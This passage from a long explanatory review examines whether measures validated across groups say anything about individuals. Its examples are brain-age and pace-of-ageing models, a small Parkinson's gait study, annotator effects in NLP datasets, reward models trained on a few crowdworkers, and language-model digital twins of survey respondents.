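The evidence for early-life influences is consistent but weak. Among 770 people, each additional kilogram of birth weight was associated with a gap 0.70 years smaller, but birth weight explained about 0.9% of the variance in the gap and was unrelated to how the gap changed. A genetic score explained about 2%, but the researchers had built it to predict the gap. Most of the variance remains unexplained, and some of it could come from illness or injury in adulthood, as in the table's third row.

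### How much of the gap comes from the rate of ageing?

Smith, Miller and Nichols (2025), in *Characterising ongoing brain aging and baseline effects from cross-sectional data*, replied that careful analysis does find a link between the gap and later change. Their method starts from a simple model of one person's gap:

gap = b + r × t

Here b is the person's gap at the youngest age in the sample, r is how much faster or slower than average they age, and t is the number of years since that youngest age. If b and r are unrelated, the variance of the gap across people is

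variance at time t = B + E × t²

where B is the variance of b and E is the variance of r. Suppose that gaps have a standard deviation of 3 years at age 45 and that rates have one of 0.1 years per year. By age 75, the variance has grown from 9 to 9 + 0.01 × 900 = 18. If everyone ages at the same rate, it stays at 9. One scan per person is therefore enough to estimate how much people's rates differ, though not to estimate any particular person's rate.

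Smith and colleagues applied this to 4,400 UK Biobank participants with two scans each, using 3,939 measurements from six types of imaging. Their model had an average error of 2.65 years. Baseline differences accounted for 77% of the variance in the brain-age gap, and differences in the rate of ageing accounted for 23%. An earlier deep-learning model had a smaller error, 2.14 years, but differences in the rate of ageing accounted for none of the variance in its gap.

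The baseline in this calculation is roughly age 46, so it includes any damage from before then. It also includes random measurement error, which makes the baseline share look somewhat larger than it is.

The second scans confirmed a positive but very weak relationship. The gap correlated with its own later change at 0.05, or about 0.25% of the variance. Smith and colleagues had at first found a negative correlation, as Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues did, and traced it to their training data. They had trained the model on tens of thousands of people, and those who came back for a second scan were slightly healthier than the rest. When they trained only on people with two scans, the negative correlation disappeared. This is a good reason to doubt the negative slope reported in 2021, but a correlation of 0.05 is still far too low to justify calling an individual's gap accelerated ageing.

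In the reply, Smith and colleagues separated the measurements that go into the gap into 16 patterns of brain ageing. The pattern most closely related to age, which mainly reflects the total volume of grey matter, showed almost no differences in rate. Another pattern, dominated by damage to white matter, had a rate share of 68% and correlated at 0.22 with its own change. It was also associated with blood pressure, which makes it plausible that ongoing damage differs between people. Combining all the patterns into one predicted age hides this difference.

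Korbmacher, Vidal‐Pineiro and colleagues (2025), in *Cross‐Sectional Brain Age Assessments Are Limited in Predicting Future Brain Change*, tried other types of scan, including diffusion imaging, which measures how water moves through brain tissue. They used follow-up scans of 2,520 UK Biobank participants, taken one to seven years after the first scans. For every type of scan, the gap explained less than 1% of the variance in overall brain change. They still think the gap could conveniently summarize the brain's current state. The participants had no neurological or psychiatric disorders, and the gap may be more informative in patients whose brains are changing quickly.

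Age matters as well. Grødem, Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues (2026), in *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life*, analysed 18,520 scans of 8,311 healthy adults. For the hippocampus, a region important for memory, they estimate that volume at age 30 explains 87% of the variance at 60 but only 45% at 80. Nobody had scans from 30 to 80, so these figures come from a statistical model that joins shorter records. The ventricles were an exception, since their size reflects differences in how they change from early adulthood. This agrees with the 2021 study, in which the gap was related to the growth of the ventricles and of white-matter damage but to hardly any other changes.

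The direction of change can differ too. *Longitudinal Brain Aging in Covariance Space* (2026) compares how relationships among brain measurements change as a person ages with how they differ between younger and older people. The two patterns were partly opposed (an alignment of −0.32 at age 30 and −0.19 at age 60), so brain ageing does not meet the conditions for ergodicity.

### Models trained on measured change

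One alternative is to train a model on how fast people have declined. The Dunedin Study has followed 1,037 people born in one New Zealand city in 1972–73 and measured 19 signs of bodily health, such as lung and kidney function, at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45. In *DunedinPACNI estimates the longitudinal Pace of Aging from a single brain image*, Whitman, Elliott and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict each person's rate of decline from a brain scan at 45. Because everyone was the same age, the model could not succeed by predicting age.

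In people left out of training, predicted and measured rates of ageing correlated at 0.42. In other studies, people with faster predicted ageing also lost hippocampal volume faster, with standardised effects of 0.15 in an Alzheimer's study and 0.09 in UK Biobank. These results are better evidence about ageing than an accurate guess of someone's age, but they still compare different people. They do not show that the score rises when one person's ageing speeds up, and Whitman and colleagues say the score is not a replacement for repeated scans.

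In *Brain-PACE*, Maddox, Newman and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on pairs of scans from the same person. The model predicts how much time passed between the scans, and dividing this prediction by the true interval gives the pace of ageing. If the model predicts four years for scans taken three years apart, the pace is 1.33. For comparison, the researchers calculated pace indirectly, by subtracting one predicted brain age from another.

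The direct method classified 42.6% of 68 people with mild cognitive impairment as ageing unusually fast, and the indirect method 20.6%. Only the direct measure was significantly related to cognitive problems and to tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. But the two methods predicted the interval about equally well in healthy people, so comparing their accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

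Nobody knows how many of the 68 were truly ageing fast, so 42.6% is not a detection rate. The cut-off is also uncertain, because it was the 95th percentile of only 81 healthy people and so depended on the four or five fastest. In one outside healthy group, the direct method classified 19% as ageing unusually slowly, when about 5% would be expected.

### Two exercise programmes for Parkinson's disease

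A model of gait, like a model of brain age, can separate groups of people without measuring how anyone changes. *Cross-Sectional Separability versus Longitudinal Response in Short-Record Parkinsonian Gait Analysis Using FEG-Pro* (Xiang, Velichko and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 people with Parkinson's disease during a 12-week exercise programme. Fourteen chose Nordic walking (walking with poles), and ten chose adapted physical activity (stretching, balance and light strength exercises). Cameras recorded them walking about six metres before and after the programme. Each recording lasted about four seconds, and the researchers used it to calculate features such as how quickly forecasts of a joint's movement become inaccurate.

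They scored their models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a correlation between predicted and actual group membership that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. The best model before the programmes told the two groups apart with an MCC of 0.604, and the best model afterwards had an MCC of 0.554. The groups differed from the start, partly because people who chose Nordic walking already walked faster (0.96 against 0.79 metres per second), so the later score alone doesn't show that the programmes affected walking in different ways.

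Xiang and colleagues then subtracted each person's pre-programme features from their post-programme features, and trained a classifier to identify the programme from these changes alone. Its mean MCC was −0.178, with a standard deviation of 0.228 over five repetitions, so it did no better than guessing. A related test gave −0.601, lower than shuffled data would usually produce. The researchers attribute the negative scores to instability in a very small sample.

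The gap between 0.604 and −0.178 exaggerates the contrast. The MCC of 0.604 for group differences is the best result from a search through many features and combinations. The researchers got −0.178 after choosing features and settings without using data from the people in the test. For a fair comparison, they would need to use that stricter procedure for the group differences too, which would probably lower the MCC.

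The study was also too small to show that the programmes had the same effect. After correction for the number of tests, the groups did not differ significantly in how any of the 1,098 features changed. But with 14 and 10 people, even a test of a single feature chosen in advance would need a true difference of about 1.2 standard deviations for an 80% chance of reaching significance. Most real differences between two exercise programmes are likely to be smaller.

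The classifier also had to detect a difference between programmes, which is a narrower task than detecting change. If both programmes had improved everyone's walking equally, a perfect measure of improvement would still have scored zero. Average walking speed rose in both groups, by 0.04 and 0.10 metres per second, but neither rise was significant.

### Validating a measure of change

Before a score is used to measure change, it should be measured repeatedly over a period when little should change, to establish how much it varies by chance. Whitman and colleagues report a test–retest reliability of 0.94, which they call excellent, but this describes how reliably the score distinguishes between people. If 6% of the variance is noise, the difference between two scores from one person has a noise standard deviation of √(2 × 0.06), or about 0.35 times the standard deviation across people. A change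 in that person's score would have to exceed about 0.7 times the standard deviation across people to fall outside the range that noise alone produces 95% of the time.

Waiting longer between measurements improves estimates of a person's rate of change more than adding measurements in between. For hippocampal volume at age 80, Grødem and colleagues estimate that the rate measured from two scans two years apart has a correlation of 0.43 with the true rate. Twelve scans over the same two years raise the correlation to 0.54, while two scans four years apart raise it to 0.62. At age 50 even long intervals reveal little, because healthy people of that age hardly differ in their rates. The need for long intervals is a problem for drug trials, because a useful marker should detect change within a few years, as *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging* points out. Long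 intervals are also impossible in a 12-week exercise study, but researchers could record people's walking on several days before and after the programme.

The measure must then respond to a change known from other evidence. Alzheimer's disease is a suitable test for brain measures because the hippocampus often shrinks by more than 3.5% a year in patients, compared with about 1% in healthy people over 60. *Brain Age Gap Progression in Individuals at Risk for Neurodegeneration* (2026) followed 71 people at risk of the disease. Their brain age gaps did not grow on average, but the gaps grew faster in people who already had more signs of early disease. For gait, researchers could record the same patients before and after a dose of medication known to improve their walking. To compare two exercise programmes, they would need to assign people at random, so that who does which programme does not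 depend on differences like the one in walking speed.

Finally, the score should compare predicted change with measured change in each person, and the model should beat the simple prediction that everyone changes by the average amount. Age is a poor target for this test because everyone gets older at the same rate. If a model's predicted age rose by one year per year for everyone, its within-person correlation with age would be perfect, but it couldn't show who is ageing faster. The target has to be something that changes at different rates in different people, such as memory or brain volume. *Predicting future brain atrophy based on longitudinal MRI* uses yearly change in the hippocampus, grey matter and ventricles as its targets, and its models consistently predicted that change better from repeated earlier scans than from a single one.

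## Annotators and simulated respondents: individual validity in language-model evaluation

Researchers who build and test language models also collect many records from the same people. Annotators are paid to write or label examples, and each may supply thousands. Survey participants answer hundreds of questions, and researchers may then use a model to answer further questions in their place. Most of these datasets have no time dimension, so researchers can't use them to test whether a model tracks changes within a person. The risk here is that a model accurately predicts how people in general, or in some group, answer a question, and researchers mistake this for accuracy about how a particular person answers it.

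### Models that recognise the annotator

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA contains 5,457 multiple-choice science questions by 84 people, and CommonsenseQA contains 11,096 everyday questions by 132. In MNLI, 380 people wrote about 400,000 sentences that follow from another sentence, contradict it, or do neither. A few people wrote most of the examples, and one wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

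Although these tasks have correct answers, a model's accuracy can depend on who wrote the questions. If one annotator tends to make the correct option the longest, for example, a model can learn to choose the longest option in that person's questions. Geva and her co-authors added an annotator number to the input of BERT, a 2018 language model. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not significant. A model can also identify the annotator from the text alone. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, it had F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

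The researchers then held out five less productive annotators at a time and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of held-out annotators. The 23-point drop comes from only about 44 questions, so its size is uncertain. Results on the other datasets were mixed. Accuracy ranged from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 points higher on CommonsenseQA, and from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher on MNLI.

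To check whether new annotators had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set, keeping the set the same size. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty cannot explain. It barely changed on MNLI, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and its annotators contributed more evenly. They recommend using different annotators for training and testing.

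### Preferences from about twenty people

Who supplied the labels matters more when the labels are preferences. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train a chatbot to produce responses the reward model scores highly. Ganesan and colleagues cite an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic as a reason to take annotators seriously. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes that dataset, reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data by the time the researchers chose whom to keep working with.

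The standard split of this dataset uses 95% of comparisons for training and 5% for testing. If the same workers appear in both sets, test accuracy mostly measures how well the model predicts further choices by those few people. Their choices may not be typical of other people's, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

OpenAI had a similar concern about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose training data came from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired a separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, to see whether the model also suited them. The new labelers agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, and the original labelers agreed with each other on 72.6%.

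A reward model can score well without distinguishing between people. If two labelers agree 72.6% of the time, a model that always picks the majority's choice will match from 73% of individual labels, if disagreement is concentrated in some comparisons, to 84%, if it is spread evenly.

### What a demographic group adds

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether knowing annotators' age or gender helps predict their labels, using 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. The title refers to Robinson's problem. Even if white annotators are on average more likely to label African-American English as toxic, a given white annotator may not be.

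Their baseline had a shared language model and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added layers shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators among the groups, which kept the extra layers but made the groups meaningless.

| F1 (out of 100) | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
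|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |

The differences were not significant for any of the four attributes. However, the model already had about 17 labels from each person, and every annotator in the test was also in the training data. The result therefore shows that group membership adds little when the model has a person's own labels, but not whether it helps predict the labels of someone new.

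In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual annotators' ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. For new texts rated by annotators in the training data, adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions, and adding a number identifying the annotator improved them much more. Neither addition improved predictions for annotators who were not in the training data.

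The researchers explain this difference by separating annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. The demographic information helped mainly with the unique profiles, which identify an annotator as an ID number would. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, the model can learn her habits from that description without learning anything about Hispanic women. In a test on new texts labeled by the same annotators, this identity leakage would have looked like knowledge of how groups differ.

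The test on new people did not hold out texts, so the model could have learned from other people's ratings of the same text. That helps every version, including the one with no information about the annotator, and makes the test easier than predicting a new person's rating of a new text.

### Reward models on new people

PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, records who gave each rating, so researchers can test a model on people whose ratings it wasn't trained on. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on ratings from 1,113 of these people and tested it on ratings from 278 others. The model picked the response they preferred 64.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

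Raj then adjusted the model's scores to each person. PRISM's participants rate responses from 0 to 100, and some tend to give higher ratings than others. For each person, Raj fitted a line from the reward model's score to the person's own ratings and pulled it towards the average line, more strongly when the person had given few ratings. The error on that person's other ratings fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.6%. The adjustment could not improve predictions of which response the person preferred, because a rising line never changes the order of two scores. Most of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so that part came from learning each person's usual rating, which a personal baseline also captures.

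Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal preferences that do change the order. An existing reward model turned each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, e. The researchers then learned weights for these numbers and split the weights into a part shared by everyone, s, and a personal part for each user, d:

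score for user u = e · (s + d_u)

The model predicts that a user will prefer the response with the higher score. Setting every d to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

The personal parts made no measurable contribution to accuracy. In Community Alignment, another preference dataset, the researchers used data from 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each, and removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The shared part improved on the original reward model's 64.0% accuracy by about 3 points for people in the training data and by 2.9 points for 60 new people. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than another user's weights did.

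The models in the phone studies did badly on new people because much of what they had learned was about particular individuals. The reward model, by contrast, has learned only what people have in common, so it does equally well on new people. Passing a cross-sectional test is therefore not evidence that a model captures individual preferences.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In an artificial dataset with conflicting preferences, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. Adding an artificial preference to PRISM's data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a form the method does not capture.

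Inconsistent ratings also make personal preferences hard to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared pairs of scores that the same person gave on similar prompts. For the median PRISM annotator, more than half of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those differences may be justified, since similar prompts are not identical, but the rest are noise that no model can predict.

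Even a benchmark built around individual needs can reward knowledge of what people generally want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models reach 70% to 75% accuracy without seeing the user's profile, because many personal criteria, such as clear structure or constructive advice, are widely shared. A personalised model that scores 75% on this benchmark may not have used the profile.

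### Giving everyone the majority answer

Some researchers use language models to imitate survey participants. They call a model a person's digital twin if it is given information about that person, such as earlier answers, and asked to answer new questions as that person would. The usual score is accuracy over all people and questions, which combines how well the model predicts the typical answer with how well it predicts who differs from it.

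Suppose 100 people answer ten yes-or-no questions. On five questions 80 people say yes, and on the other five 80 say no. Each person disagrees with the majority twice, once in each set of five. One model always predicts the majority answer. Another predicts 20 dissenters per question but identifies only ten correctly, so it misses ten real dissenters and wrongly labels ten other people as dissenters.

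| | Majority answer for everyone | Finds half the dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation over all answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation across people within each question | 0 | 0.375 |

The two pooled scores are the same, although the model that gives everyone the majority answer has no information about any individual. Its correlation within a question is undefined because its answers don't vary, but researchers usually count it as zero. The 0.60 comes from the formula for the pooled correlation, with questions in place of people. Differences between questions make up 36% of the variance in the answers, and √0.36 is 0.60.

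In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, to predict the participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Prediction | Accuracy |
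|---|---|
| Random answer | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographics, the model was barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Given the interview and survey answers, it closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency, which is good evidence that it learned about individuals. Its answers also matched the person it imitated more often (73%) than they matched a simulation with no personal information (64%). With demographics alone, its answers matched the person 61% of the time and the simulation 75% of the time.

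Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by participants' consistency, which makes the result look better. This ratio adjusts for people's inconsistency but not for how easy the questions are. The best simulation scores 92% on this scale, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. An early version of the study became known for a figure of 85%.

The gains also depended on the kind of question. In economic games played for real money, the simulation with the most information was off by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice.

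### Correlation across people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score from 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The twins used data from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), for which 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

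| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Someone who saw only the 0.748 might think that the twins knew their people well. But a model with no personal information scored nearly as much, and the full set of answers did not improve accuracy significantly over demographics. The correlations show that the earlier answers did help to tell people apart, though only a little. (The correlation is above zero even without personal information because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

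The two scores can diverge because accuracy depends on levels as well as order. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins answer 3 and 3, or 3 and 5, each answer is off by one point, but only 3 and 5 keeps the two people in the right order.

Noise in people's answers is unlikely to explain the weak correlation. Even if only half the variance in each outcome were reliable, correcting for attenuation would raise the correlation from 0.197 to just 0.28.

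Peng and colleagues also point out that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations because they correlated answers across questions for each participant. A twin can do well on that measure by giving high answers to the questions that usually get them. The personality results in the current version of Park and colleagues' study fit this explanation. Predictions from the model given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' scores on five traits, but their average error was the same as that of predicting the sample average for everyone.

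In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both correlations for six language models on the *Twin-2K-500* data. Accuracy was 68% to 72%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would give. Correlations across a person's answers were medium to large. In data collected during the pandemic, a rare case with a time dimension, telling the models the date and recent events hardly affected their accuracy.

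Higher correlations across people are possible. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey. The highest accuracy was 78.8%, and a different model had the highest correlation across people, 0.590. One likely reason for the higher correlation is that the survey covers employment, family and household equipment, so a person's other answers often imply the missing one. Peng and colleagues asked their participants about new situations, which is closer to how a company would use a twin to test a new product.

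### Estimating a population's answers

Many users of simulated respondents need only aggregate results. A pollster who wants to know how many people support a tax can get an accurate total from a model that is wrong about some individuals, because those errors can cancel out. Aggregate accuracy is the right target for this purpose, and choosing a model by its individual accuracy can even mean choosing one that estimates the total less accurately.

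Suppose 60% of people support the tax. A model that answers yes for everyone is correct for 60% of individuals but estimates support at 100%. A model that answers yes for a random 60% is correct for only 52% of individuals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but it correctly estimates support at 60%. The pollster should use the second model, although it has no information about who supports the tax.

Some results support this use. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents' average answers put 22 candidate questions in much the same order as real people's did, with a rank correlation of 0.71. That could help a survey team choose questions, although the simulated respondents agreed with each other too much. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares the simulated and real shares of people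 giving each answer. On held-out questions, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real shares, compared with 5.6% if the national figure were used instead.

Other uses need more than the right share of people giving each answer. A sociologist studying whether people who distrust the courts also distrust the press needs both answers from the same simulated person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) notes that comparing answers one question at a time does not test these relationships. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average strength of the correlation between two survey questions was 0.12 among real participants, 0.21 in the simulation given the most information, and 0.36 in the one given only demographics.

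Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found a close parallel to Robinson's contrast between states and people. Two small language models answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey on behalf of respondents in 30 countries. When the models were given only a respondent's basic demographics, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Predictions of how individuals within a country differed were close to worthless in every version, and were no better in countries whose averages the models got right.

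Aggregate accuracy should also be compared with baselines. Wang found that averaging neighbouring countries' survey results, without a language model, estimated a country's answers more accurately than every simulation. In their mega-study, Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

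The simulated people may also be unnecessary. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) reports that with two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. If each simulated person gives the more likely answer, an experience that most people haven't had disappears from the total. Asking the same model what share of the population would give each answer, instead of simulating individuals, roughly halved the error, from 12.39 to 6.27.
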